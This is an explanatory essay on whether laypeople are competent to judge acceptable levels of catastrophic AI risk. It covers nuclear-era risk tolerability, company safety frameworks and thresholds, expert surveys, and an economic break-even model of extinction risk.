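# Acceptable levels of AI risk: is the choice a value judgment that laypeople are competent to make?

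## What is the argument that laypeople can judge how much AI risk is acceptable?

An acceptable risk is one that a person or society is willing to bear, given the benefits of an option and the alternatives to it. Engineers, regulators and philosophers have argued since the 1960s about who is fit to set acceptable levels of risk, first for nuclear power and later for other industrial hazards. The argument now extends to artificial intelligence, which many of the people building it think could cause a catastrophe. One long-standing position gives ordinary people a large part in the decision. Its defenders hold that experts should estimate how likely an AI catastrophe is, but that how high a probability society should accept is an ethical question that people with no technical training can answer.

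Suppose a government could speed up the development of AI at a 1% chance of a catastrophe that would kill a tenth of humanity. The gains could be large, to judge by the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, an account of a survey from June and July 2026. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert on the institute's panel expects 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050, against 1.65 million if it progresses slowly. US life expectancy reaches 95 years by 2100 instead of 85, and advanced economies grow by 5% a year in 2050, more than double their recent pace. (Many of the forecasters doubted that any of this would leave people more satisfied with their lives.)

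A person who hesitates over this offer may be asking whether the chance is really 1%, which is a question about how AI systems behave and how well safeguards hold. Or they may be asking whether 1% is too much, which people can dispute even when they agree on the figure. With about 8 billion people alive, a 1% chance of losing a tenth of them comes to 8 million expected deaths. The 1.15 million lives saved each year from the three diseases would match that in about seven years, so anyone who cares only about expected deaths has a reason to say yes. More measurement would not settle their disagreement with people who accept all these figures and still refuse, perhaps because they think the collapse of whole societies is worse than the same number of deaths spread over decades, or because nobody asked the people who would die.

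Even attentive readers confuse how much AI risk is acceptable with how large the risk is. In 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working on safety at OpenAI, wrote that his "Faust parameter", the probability of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions, might be as high as 2%. He recounts in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* that some readers took this for his estimate of the risk. When pressed for an estimate, he also gave about 2%, this time for the chance that the race to build generative AI plays a central part in human extinction, and he favoured going ahead with extreme caution. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) judges the present risk unacceptable. He gives no exact limit but places it far below the current risk, which he puts well into double-digit percentages.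 A limit of 2% would fit that description, so the two may disagree only about the size of the risk.

### Terms

A hazard is something that could cause harm, and a risk combines that harm with its probability. *Understanding Hazards and Risks*, a chapter of the US National Research Council's 1989 report on risk communication, compares a region that has a severe hurricane once in 200 years with one that has an equally severe hurricane every 20 years. Both face the same hazard, but the first faces a tenth of the risk. Similarly, an AI model that can help design a pathogen is a hazard whatever its safeguards, but the risk depends on who can access the model and how well the safeguards work. Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes death or loss of control on the scale of a whole society or the human species.

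Risk assessment means estimating how likely a harm is and how large it would be, while risk evaluation means deciding whether the estimated risk is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) compares AI practice with the international standards for managing risk, and describes evaluation as checking the estimates against criteria that an organisation set at the planning stage. Someone therefore has to decide how much risk would be too much before anyone has measured the risk.

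According to *Understanding Hazards and Risks*, people always choose between options, each with its own dangers and benefits, and never between risks. Häggström gives the example of a taxi driver who offers to jump a canal bridge that has begun to open. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, and no sane passenger would agree to it. Some passengers would accept the same risk if one of them were bleeding to death and the hospital were across the canal.

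The classic distinction between tolerating a risk and accepting it comes from Britain's industrial safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988). People tolerate a risk when they live with it for the sake of certain benefits, trust that somebody is controlling it properly, and keep watching it and reducing it where possible. They accept a risk, in this narrower sense, when they are prepared to take it more or less as it stands. Ziosi and colleagues report that UK nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable, with a wide band in between that people might tolerate. The difference matters in polls about AI, because a respondent who says "I could live with 1%" may mean that 1% is fine, or that it will do for now so long as developers keep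 reducing it. Plenty of people also bear risks that they neither accept nor tolerate, because they cannot avoid them. Writers on AI seldom separate the two terms, and the broad sense of "acceptable risk", any level that a person is willing to bear for a given option, covers both tolerating and accepting.

A layperson is someone without technical training in AI or risk analysis. Most judges, nurses and members of parliament are laypeople in this sense.

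### How large experts think the risk is

Expert estimates of catastrophic AI risk depend heavily on what the experts assume. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel considered in May and June 2026 an AI-caused catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. The median expert put the probability by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly, and at 10% if AI soon matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. The figures in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 survey of 272 experts, look far more alarming, with at least a 10% probability of a catastrophic outcome within five years in each of 18 of 24 areas of risk. But its threshold for a catastrophe was much lower, and included damage of more than $100 billion or a collapse of democratic norms. Deciding what counts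 as a catastrophe is a value judgment within the risk assessment, and readers who look only at the percentages will miss it.

The spread between 2% and 10% matters more to some people than to others. *Understanding Hazards and Risks* includes a useful check, asking whether the decision would change if an estimate were wrong by a factor of 2, 10 or 100. People who would accept at most a one-in-a-million chance can refuse without waiting for the experts to agree, since both figures are far above their limit. People with a limit of 5% need a more settled estimate, as do those who count only expected deaths. On the panel's medians, rapid progress adds about 8 percentage points of risk by 2100, or at least 64 million expected deaths, and the lives saved from the three diseases would take more than fifty years to match that, instead of seven.

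### The argument in four premises

The case for lay judgment rests on four premises:

1. How much risk to accept depends on values as well as facts.
2. Technical expertise gives no special authority over those values.
3. Laypeople can form adequate judgments about those values.
4. Researchers and public bodies can separate out laypeople's factual errors, or correct them.

If all four hold, laypeople are competent to judge how much AI risk is acceptable, provided experts tell them how large the risk is.

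Drinking water illustrates premise 1. Chlorine kills the organisms that cause typhoid, but it also reacts in the water to form substances that cause cancer. According to *Understanding Hazards and Risks*, experts agree that these cancers will kill fewer people than typhoid once did. That may still not be enough for a decision, because typhoid is an acute disease that doctors can usually treat, while cancer is a chronic one that they often cannot. Using a formula, such as the fewest expected deaths, would not avoid the value judgment, because choosing the formula is itself a value judgment.

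Premise 2 is narrower than it sounds. An AI researcher knows far more than a nurse about whether a safeguard will hold, but technical training doesn't cover how many malaria deaths must be prevented to justify a chance of losing a country. Moral philosophers, or officials who have spent careers weighing lives against budgets, could still claim an authority that engineers lack. The premise also allows that everybody may judge such matters badly.

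Given that possibility, the argument depends mostly on premise 3. The Health and Safety Executive reported that many experts thought numbers for industrial risks were too difficult for people generally to grasp, and that most ordinary people only wished to believe there was no risk at all. The Executive itself had a higher opinion of the public, partly because people can judge everyday chances by experience. For example, a woman who wants a child does not change her mind on learning that the average chance of dying as a result is about 1 in 10,000. AI is a hard case because nobody has experienced an AI catastrophe.

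The argument includes premise 4 because people's evaluation of a risk depends on their assessment of the facts. A person who refuses a 1% risk may believe that the true figure is 30%, or that the promised cures will never arrive, and the refusal is then poor evidence of the person's values. An interviewer can try to keep such beliefs out of the answers by asking people to suppose that the chance is exactly 1%, or can give them the facts beforehand. The confusion among Aaronson's readers suggests that asking people to suppose a figure will not fully keep their own beliefs out.

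Being competent to judge a risk does not give someone a right to decide. The Health and Safety Executive held that final judgments belong to the people who bear a risk and not to experts alone, and that claim depends on their exposure, whatever their skill. Voters likewise have a say on many matters they understand poorly. Conversely, a dam endangers the people who live near it and benefits people farther away, and any of them may judge the danger well without being able to settle the matter for the rest. The Executive left such conflicts to public discussion, representative institutions and legal processes. Proof that laypeople are competent would give their answers to an opinion poll weight in those processes, but would not make the poll a substitute for them.

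### What competence would require

There is no known correct answer to how much catastrophic AI risk is acceptable, so a test of competence has to look at how people reach their answers. "Competent" could mean understanding the question, answering it consistently, responding to relevant reasons, or knowing one's own interests, and a person may do some of these but not others.

To understand the question, a person has to know what the 1% is a chance of, over what period and for which option, which is harder than it looks. For example, Häggström warns against applying a 2% limit separately to each new AI model, because the risk accumulates across releases. If each release carries a 2% chance of extinction, the probability that humanity is still alive falls below one half at the 35th release (0.98^35 ≈ 0.49).

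Consistency means giving equivalent answers to equivalent questions. A person who accepts a project that is 99% safe but refuses one with a 1% chance of catastrophe is inconsistent, because the two risks are the same. Answers should also change when there is a good reason, and only then. A larger medical gain, or a slower and safer route to the same cures, is a good reason to change one's limit on acceptable risk, but the order of the questions on a form is not.

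Laypeople seem most competent to judge their own interests, since no expert knows better than a farmer what ten more years of life would mean to that farmer. But this knowledge isn't enough to judge catastrophic risk. If there is a 1% chance that a tenth of humanity dies, each person's chance of dying is on average 1 in 1,000. The Health and Safety Executive puts the yearly risk of death for someone who climbs rocks solo for five hours every weekend at 1 in 100. In terms of self-interest alone, the gamble on AI is therefore ten times safer than a year of such climbing, and whatever makes it seem worse has to do with other people.

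How much competence to require is a further choice. Surgeons tell patients the risk of dying in an operation and let them decide, without first testing their knowledge of anatomy, and most adults are competent by that standard. A patient risks only one life, which is a reason to require more competence when everyone's life is at risk. Experts would have to meet the same standard, because an engineer's answers about whether a 1% risk is too high can be as inconsistent as anyone else's.

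### From nuclear power to AI

The argument grew out of disputes over nuclear power in the 1960s and 1970s. Engineers calculated that a serious reactor accident was very unlikely, but much of the public still objected. Nobody then had an established method for deciding how much industrial risk was acceptable, according to *Risk Acceptance Criteria or "How Safe is Safe Enough?"*, a short history by the risk analysis firm Quest Consultants. In 1969 Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer, proposed comparing the risk of an industrial activity with the risks people already run, and separating the risks they choose, such as driving or rock climbing, from those they do not.

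This method doesn't require asking experts or laypeople for their opinions. It also assumes that people accept the risks they bear, although they may never have heard of them. In the 1970s psychologists tried asking people directly. This began the psychometric paradigm, in which researchers have people rate many hazards on scales and look for the features that explain their judgments. Meanwhile, writers on safety were coming to agree that scientists should estimate a risk and the public or its representatives should decide whether it is acceptable.

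A public inquiry brought that division into official policy in Britain. In his 1986 report on a proposed reactor at Sizewell, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that the Health and Safety Executive publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk, and wrote that the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation. The Executive acknowledged that discussion of industrial risks had until then tended to be left to experts. It published its figures in 1988, invited comments, and issued a revised version in 1992 after a second inquiry, into a reactor at Hinkley Point. By then British regulators were applying the approach to other major industrial risks.

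Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compare two ways of specifying how much AI risk is acceptable. A risk threshold is a level of risk above which a developer may not build or release a system. A capability threshold is an ability of the system that triggers safeguards, and it stands in for a risk threshold. They consider risk thresholds more principled. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) draws on Starr's work to object to AI technologists setting society's risk tolerances without democratic deliberation. In a survey that Noetel (2026) describes in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, 94% of 933 Australians expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Ziosi and colleagues point out that in American aviation the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, whereas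 the leading AI companies apply thresholds that differ from one company to the next.

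## Who decides the acceptable level of AI risk today?

The companies that build the most advanced AI systems mostly decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. Governments have asked them to set limits, and laws in California and the European Union now push them to write those limits down. No government has yet set a general limit of its own, though regulators have done so for aircraft and nuclear reactors.

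### From the Seoul commitments to law

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Koessler and colleagues report that the companies promised to set thresholds at which a system's severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. The commitments let each company decide what to measure, such as a system's abilities, estimated risk or safeguards, and where to set the thresholds.

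More companies signed later, but some did not publish the safety framework they had promised, a document explaining how a company will manage catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, counted twelve signatories that had published one and six, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that had not. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed nor published a framework.

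Two laws now refer to these frameworks. California requires large developers to publish one, and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate their own framework. A company that sets lax limits therefore has a lower risk of being fined than one that sets strict limits.

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning roughly the risk of large-scale harm to public health, safety or society. A company can show that it meets these duties by signing a Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signatories define and justify their own criteria for deciding whether a systemic risk is acceptable, usually as tiers of model capability. They send the frameworks containing these criteria to the Commission's AI Office, which can question them.

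In practice, this separates risk evaluation from risk assessment. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published a template, based mainly on the Code, in which a company analyses a risk and then decides whether to accept it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for the EU and Californian rules, follows the same order, with tiers for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. When it published this document in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

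### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold specifies a harm and a probability. For example, a company might refuse to release any system that raises the chance of terrorists acquiring a biological weapon by more than 0.01 percentage points.

A capability threshold specifies only what a system can do. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a goal. Applying this threshold does not require anyone to estimate how likely an attack is. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the threshold. It tightened its security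 and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements.

Companies rely on capability thresholds mainly because they can test a model's abilities but cannot reliably estimate its risk. Koessler and colleagues point out that there is little data from past AI incidents, that researchers poorly understand why AI systems fail, and that nobody holds all the relevant information. Developers know what their models can do, but governments know more about who might misuse them. Companies may also prefer to avoid explicit risk limits because, as Stelling and colleagues observe, such limits make any weakening of standards visible.

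Koessler and colleagues recommend using both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. A company would decide how much risk is acceptable, work out how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and set its capability thresholds where the risk would exceed that limit without further safeguards. When they wrote in 2024, companies had mostly considered whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm, and paid little attention to how likely that was. Neglecting likelihood can make a threshold too loose. It can also make a threshold too strict, because attackers may have no access to the model, or society may have improved its defences.

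Capability thresholds are also becoming harder to apply. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to do the work of a junior AI researcher. In February, the company acknowledged that confidently ruling this out for a new model required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026).

### Hidden judgments of acceptability

Companies use capability thresholds to decide when to add safeguards, but someone still has to decide when the safeguards are good enough. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model that has reached the "High" threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, and a group of the company's own leaders recommends what safeguards that takes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, recommends that developers make a strong argument that their users will not become "significantly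 more likely" to cause a catastrophe.

Suppose the chance of a biological attack that kills a million people is 1 in 1,000 a year, and a new model would raise it to 1.1 in 1,000. The increase would cause 100 more deaths a year on average. Whether that counts as "significant" is a value judgment.

Anthropic makes part of this judgment openly. Every three to six months it publishes a report that must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and the employee in charge of the policy make the final decision. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI welcome these reports as a gain in transparency, but note that the reports still rely largely on the company's own account.

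Marginal risk, the risk that a system adds to what would exist without it, can hide a similar judgment. It is a reasonable measure for existing dangers. Criminals were attacking hospitals' computers long before they had AI, for example, so developers can ask how much worse a model makes those attacks. Koessler and colleagues recommend measuring such risks this way, provided that developers state the increase in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. But it is hard to decide whether the risk that would exist anyway includes the risk from competitors' models.

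Suppose that five companies have equally dangerous models, and that releasing any one of them would create a 1% chance of catastrophe. Once one company releases its model, each of the others can truthfully say that the marginal risk of releasing its own is negligible. Even the first company may have released its model because it expected the others to release theirs, a spiral that Koessler and colleagues warn about. The world then faces a 1% risk, though perhaps none of the five companies ever asked whether that was acceptable.

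Leading companies have adopted this reasoning. Fortune (2025) reported that, after an update that April, OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Anthropic used to commit to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did, although Stelling and colleagues found a clause that let it lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. It dropped the commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace.

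That argument has some force, since a company that pauses alone may not make the world any safer. But if every developer accepts it, competition determines the total risk. Anthropic's current policy has some protections against this. The company must acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total. If a decision depends heavily on marginal risk, the board and a separate body of trustees must approve it. Anthropic also recommends that third parties judge the safety arguments of all leading developers, which would mean it no longer makes the decision itself.

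### How much say the public has

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% means the framework does not mention the subject, and 100% means it meets the highest standard. One criterion is whether a company seeks outside guidance, including from the public, when it sets the most risk it will accept (its risk tolerance). Almost every company scored 0%. Google DeepMind scored 10% for mentioning relevant research and information from industry forums, neither of which involves the public.

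The companies scored poorly on most other things too, with overall marks between 8% (Cohere) and 34% (Anthropic), and a median of 18%. No company stated its tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. xAI came close to stating the severity part, with a threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or attacks on critical infrastructure. OpenAI's threshold for severe harm was much higher, at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Neither company said what probability of such harm it would accept.

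These scores measure what companies have written, and a company may consult more widely than its framework shows. SaferAI also helped write one of the twelve frameworks, that of the Emirati company G42. Anthropic has replaced the version of its framework that the assessors scored, but the new procedure for its risk reports still involves outside experts but not the public.

Experts on AI policy do not favour leaving the decision to companies. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, invited 379 experts to take part in a survey in September and October 2024, and 166 did. Most of those invited belonged to a network of AI experts run by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, and the rest were AI researchers from outside it. They rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). These are the average ratings for who should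 set thresholds and who should provide input:

| Proposal | Average rating |
|---|---|
| **Who should set thresholds** | |
| Panels of stakeholders | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments later | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| **Who should provide input** | |
| Academic and research institutions | 1.43 |
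| Civil society organisations | 1.28 |
| Intergovernmental organisations | 1.19 |
| AI companies | 1.12 |
| The people most affected by the risks | 1.04 |
| The public | 0.66 |

Of the 98 statements, the experts most strongly rejected the one that AI companies alone should set thresholds, which is close to how things work now. They supported public input, but less than input from any other group on the list, and some worried that the public lacks the technical knowledge to contribute much.

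The experts were rating different groups' input into thresholds of every kind, including limits on the computing power used to train a model, where technical knowledge matters a lot. Their answers therefore don't show how much weight they would give the public in deciding how much risk is acceptable. They also rated the people most affected well above the public. That makes sense for a biased hiring tool, which harms some people more than others, but the public would be the people most affected by a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity.

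Schuett and colleagues also report on an online consultation, open to anyone, that drew 45 participants. Eight of them stressed the importance of consulting the public on thresholds, and twelve stressed the importance of expert assessment.

### Aviation and nuclear power

In aviation and nuclear power, public authorities set the acceptable level of risk. Since 1988 the US aviation regulator has held that a failure that would stop an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators apply the limits described earlier, of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million a year. When the US nuclear regulator set its safety goals in 1983, it consulted the public and compared the risks of nuclear power with those of coal. Laypeople did not choose these numbers, but the regulators that chose them answer to governments and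 do not profit from the risk.

Regulators' risk limits also contain value judgments. According to Koessler and colleagues, when the number of deaths in a possible accident rises tenfold, the Dutch nuclear limit on its probability falls a hundredfold. The Dutch rule thus treats one accident that kills 100 people as worse than ten accidents that kill 10 each. The yearly probability that authorities accept for an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. Few regulators seem to have weighed costs against benefits systematically, and most appear to have reviewed and copied the limits of other industries or countries.

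People disagree about whether AI regulators should copy them as well. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues gave an average rating of 0.61 to basing AI risk thresholds on those of other safety-critical industries, but 0.82 to the view that such thresholds are not enough because AI is uniquely complex and uncertain. AI has no equivalent of aviation's decades of accident statistics or its natural unit, the flight hour. Engineers in older industries also learned from accidents, which may be impossible with AI if the first serious accident is irreversible. AI's benefits could also be much broader than a power station's, which might justify accepting more risk.

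The Dutch formula would allow an event that kills 800 million people, a tenth of humanity, a yearly probability of about 1 in 600 billion billion. Nobody could ever show that an AI system met that limit. That is a good reason not to copy limits from other fields, but it doesn't settle whether a public authority should set a limit for AI.

### The cases for developers, regulators and the public

Developers can act faster than regulators and know their models best, which are reasons to let them set the acceptable level of risk. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, while British regulators took six years to get from the Sizewell report to revised figures. But the changes from month to month are mostly in what the models can do and how to test them, and the level of risk that people will accept for a given benefit need not change with every release.

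A more serious objection to a fixed limit, whoever sets it, is that risk estimates are unreliable. A limit of 1% is of little use if credible estimates run from 0.1% to 20%. It could even do harm by giving companies a reason to produce estimates just below it. The surveyed experts were very worried that companies would downplay risks to stay within a threshold (1.44), and they were evenly divided on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block a release (0.00). Koessler and colleagues conclude that, for now, risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. Poor estimates also raise a question of values, because a regulator has to choose between a strict limit that would sometimes block a safe system and a loose one that would sometimes let a dangerous system through.

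Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate actors to set the acceptable level of risk. A catastrophe would mostly harm people outside the company, so a company has weaker incentives than a regulator to choose what is best for society. Regulators can also demand a company's risk estimates and the reasoning behind them. But regulators have less expertise. They may need to make their own estimates to check the company's, and the company knows far more about its models.

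The case for public input starts from the fact that developers already make choices about acceptable risk, usually without stating them. Any decision to release a powerful model implies a judgment about how much weight future generations deserve, or how cautious to be when the evidence is poor. Regulators could consult the public on a general limit instead of holding a vote on every model. Developers could then turn that limit into capability thresholds and test their models against them. Britain's Health and Safety Executive consulted the public in a similar way on its nuclear limits.

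## Is the acceptable level a technical question or an ethical one?

The argument for lay judgment starts from the premise that regulators cannot calculate the acceptable level of AI risk from facts alone, because how much risk to accept also depends on values. If they could, they would not need to consult the public about it. Hardly anyone now rejects this premise outright. People still disagree about how much of the answer depends on values, and about whether experts could measure those values as they measure other things.

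### Measuring risk and judging safety

William Lowrance, an American writer on science policy, gave the standard argument that acceptable risk is a value judgment in *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976). He argued that engineers measure only risk, which is scientific work, and that a thing is safe if people judge its risks to be acceptable, which is a personal or political decision. For example, doctors may call a drug that kills 1 patient in 10,000 safe as a treatment for leukaemia and unsafe as a treatment for hay fever, although the laboratory results are the same in both cases.

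A recent proposal for certifying AI systems follows the same division. Levy and Perl (2026) point out in *Bounding the Black Box* that AI laws in many countries require developers to keep risks acceptable, but that none of the major laws includes a number for acceptable risk. They would have a public authority set the highest acceptable probability of failure and the range of conditions in which the system has to work, a step they call "a normative act". Engineers would then make many small random changes to the system's inputs and estimate how often it fails. For an automatic braking system, the authority would decide how often the brakes may fail, and the engineers would estimate whether they fail more often than that.

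The method covers only accidental failures, so it would not help a regulator who worries that terrorists will misuse a model.

### Why there is no single acceptable number

Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and three other decision researchers made a fuller case for the premise in *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (1980), a report for the US nuclear regulator that they turned into a book, *Acceptable Risk*, in 1981. They argued that people choose between options, not between risks, so no single number can express the risk a society finds acceptable.

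*Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, 1994) describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency looked in the 1980s for a level of risk that it could call acceptable in every case. After a court case about vinyl chloride, a carcinogenic gas used to make plastics, the agency had concluded that it had to determine an acceptable risk for each type of polluter. It surveyed the health risks that Americans faced and the limits that other institutions had set, but found no such level. Instead it listed factors that might matter, such as how severe and reversible the harm is, whether people run the risk voluntarily, whether anyone compensates them, and what the alternatives are. Toxicologists can find out whether a harm is reversible, but not how much more risk people should accept if it is.

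Fischhoff adds that a fixed limit ignores differences between the people it protects. Suppose a regulator allows a one-in-a-million chance of death at a factory's fence. One person living there is a middle-aged employee who chose a cheap house near the gate to avoid a nerve-racking commute. Another is a child whose parents could not afford to move when the factory opened. Both face the same risk, but only the employee benefits in return.

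### The values inside three neutral-looking methods

Fischhoff and colleagues examined three ways of deciding how much risk is acceptable: trusting professionals, following precedent, and formal analysis. They concluded that all three involve value judgments, even though each can look like a way to avoid the ethical argument. They also concluded that choosing a method is a political decision, because each tends to favour particular interests and answers.

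Relying on professional judgment means letting technical experts devise the solution. A structural engineer knows what load will break a beam. But deciding how much stronger to make the beam also means deciding how much of the client's money to spend on preventing a collapse, which is not a technical question. Established professions usually answer it through codes of practice, which record the balance between safety and expense that earlier engineers and their clients thought reasonable. AI developers have no such tradition. At OpenAI, as the previous section described, a group of the company's own leaders recommends which safeguards are sufficient, and the company bears the cost of stricter ones.

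Following precedent means using the risks people already run as a guide, as Starr did in 1969. A regulator who took the old death rate in asbestos factories as a benchmark would endorse a risk that employers often hid from their workers. Regulators must also choose which precedent to follow, and existing limits differ so widely that this choice can matter more than anything engineers discover about the technology.

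Formal analysis means listing the options, estimating the consequences of each, attaching values to those consequences and calculating which option is best. The most common kind is cost-benefit analysis, which expresses gains and losses in money and adds them up over everyone affected. According to Fischhoff, its usual justification is that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers and still come out ahead, but the winners don't have to compensate them. An analyst can therefore approve a hazardous landfill that slightly benefits a large region and badly harms the few people who live beside it. Whether one person's gain can make up for another's loss is a moral question, and many people think the answer depends on whether the losers consented.

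Formal analysis has the advantage that its users must write down their assumptions, so anyone can change one assumption at a time and see how much the answer changes.

### A break-even probability of extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones applies this kind of analysis to AI in *The A.I. Dilemma* (working paper 2023, journal version 2024), weighing faster economic growth against the chance that AI kills everyone. He imagines a planner deciding whether to adopt a powerful AI, who wants to maximise the total welfare of present and future people.

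Let p be the probability that adopting the AI leads at once to human extinction. Let W₀ be total welfare without the AI, and W₁ total welfare if people adopt it and survive. Jones sets the welfare of the dead at zero, so adopting the AI has an expected welfare of (1 − p) × W₁. The two options are equally good at the break-even probability p*, where

(1 − p*) × W₁ = W₀, which gives p* = 1 − W₀/W₁.

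If AI would double total welfare, for example, the planner should accept any risk of extinction up to 50%.

To calculate W₀ and W₁, Jones needs to know how much people benefit from being richer. Let c be a person's yearly consumption, measured so that c = 1 for the average American today. An extra dollar matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, and the coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ (gamma), measures how fast the benefit of an extra dollar falls as consumption rises. A person with γ = 1 would accept an even chance of doubling or halving their consumption. With γ = 2, they would accept an even chance of doubling it only if they risked losing no more than a third, and with γ = 3, no more than about a quarter.

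When γ = 2, the welfare that a person gets from a year of life is

u(c) = a − 1/c,

where the constant a determines how good life is compared with death. Jones sets it using the figure of about $10 million that US analysts commonly put on a life. Spread over the 40 years that a 40-year-old might have left, that makes a year of life worth $250,000, or about six times the average consumption of $40,000. An average American must therefore get a welfare of 6 from each year, so a = 7.

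Let g be the growth rate of consumption, and let r be the rate at which later years count for less in the total. Jones uses r = 2%. Half of this reflects a death rate of 1% a year, and the other half is the planner's discount on future welfare after allowing for births. Adding up all future years gives

W = a/r − 1/(r + g).

Jones assumes that consumption grows by 2% a year without AI and by 10% with it:

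- Without AI, W₀ = 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 350 − 25 = 325.
- With AI, W₁ = 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 = 350 − 8.3 = 341.7.
- The break-even probability is p* = 1 − 325/341.7 = 4.9%.

A planner with these values should accept a 4% chance of extinction in return for 10% growth, and refuse a 6% chance.

The limit is low because more wealth would add little to welfare. When γ = 2, a person's annual welfare cannot exceed 7, however rich they become, and the average American is already at 6. Even if AI made everyone infinitely rich on the first day, the break-even probability would rise only to 7.1%.

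Longer lives make a much bigger difference. If AI also halves the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, people live 200 years on average instead of 100. Then r falls to 1.5%, W₁ = 7/0.015 − 1/0.115 = 458, and the break-even probability becomes 1 − 325/458 = 29%. Extra years of life do not lose their value the way extra wealth does, and years of life are also what extinction would take away.

Jones's results for three degrees of risk aversion are as follows:

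| If humanity survives, AI brings | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35.0% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57.2% | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Infinite wealth at once | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Infinite wealth at once and half the death rate | 95.1% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

Within each row, the facts are the same and only the planner's risk aversion (γ) changes. If AI brought 10% growth at a 10% risk of extinction, a planner with γ close to 1 should go ahead, while one with γ = 2 should refuse. The two planners could agree about everything that AI researchers study and still disagree about what to do.

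Within a column, the values stay the same and the facts change, and the limits can differ just as much. For a planner with γ = 3, the limit rises from 1.9% to 26.5% if AI will halve the death rate. In a simpler model, also by Jones, people choose how long to run the AI and face a risk of extinction each year they run it. With γ = 1 and a risk of 1% a year, they should run it for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction overall. If the risk is 2% a year, they should never switch it on. Premise 1 therefore still leaves experts much to estimate, since the growth rates, the effect on mortality and the probability of extinction are all factual inputs.

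### Other value judgments in the calculation

Besides risk aversion, Jones's model requires a value judgment about how much weight to give the future. Jones tries a much lower discount on future welfare in the case where AI brings infinite wealth and γ = 2. If AI does not extend life, the limit falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because the future welfare lost to extinction counts for more. If AI halves the death rate, the limit rises from 30% to 91%. With longer lives and a low discount, the distant future counts almost as much as the present, so the total welfare of a surviving humanity becomes enormous.

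Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person has a 10% chance of dying either way. He acknowledges that many people feel the two are different, and that counting extinction as worse would lower the limits.

The limit also depends on whose welfare sets it. Jones notes that poor people have more to gain from growth and should be more willing to gamble. With γ = 2 and no change in mortality, his formula gives a limit of 10% for someone who consumes half the American average, 4.9% for an average American and 2.4% for someone who consumes twice the average. Fischhoff proposed in 1994 that a technology's risk is acceptable only if the benefits outweigh the risks for every member of society. His rule would allow a limit no higher than 2.4%. A planner who adds up everyone's welfare could set a higher one, and economics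 cannot settle which rule is right.

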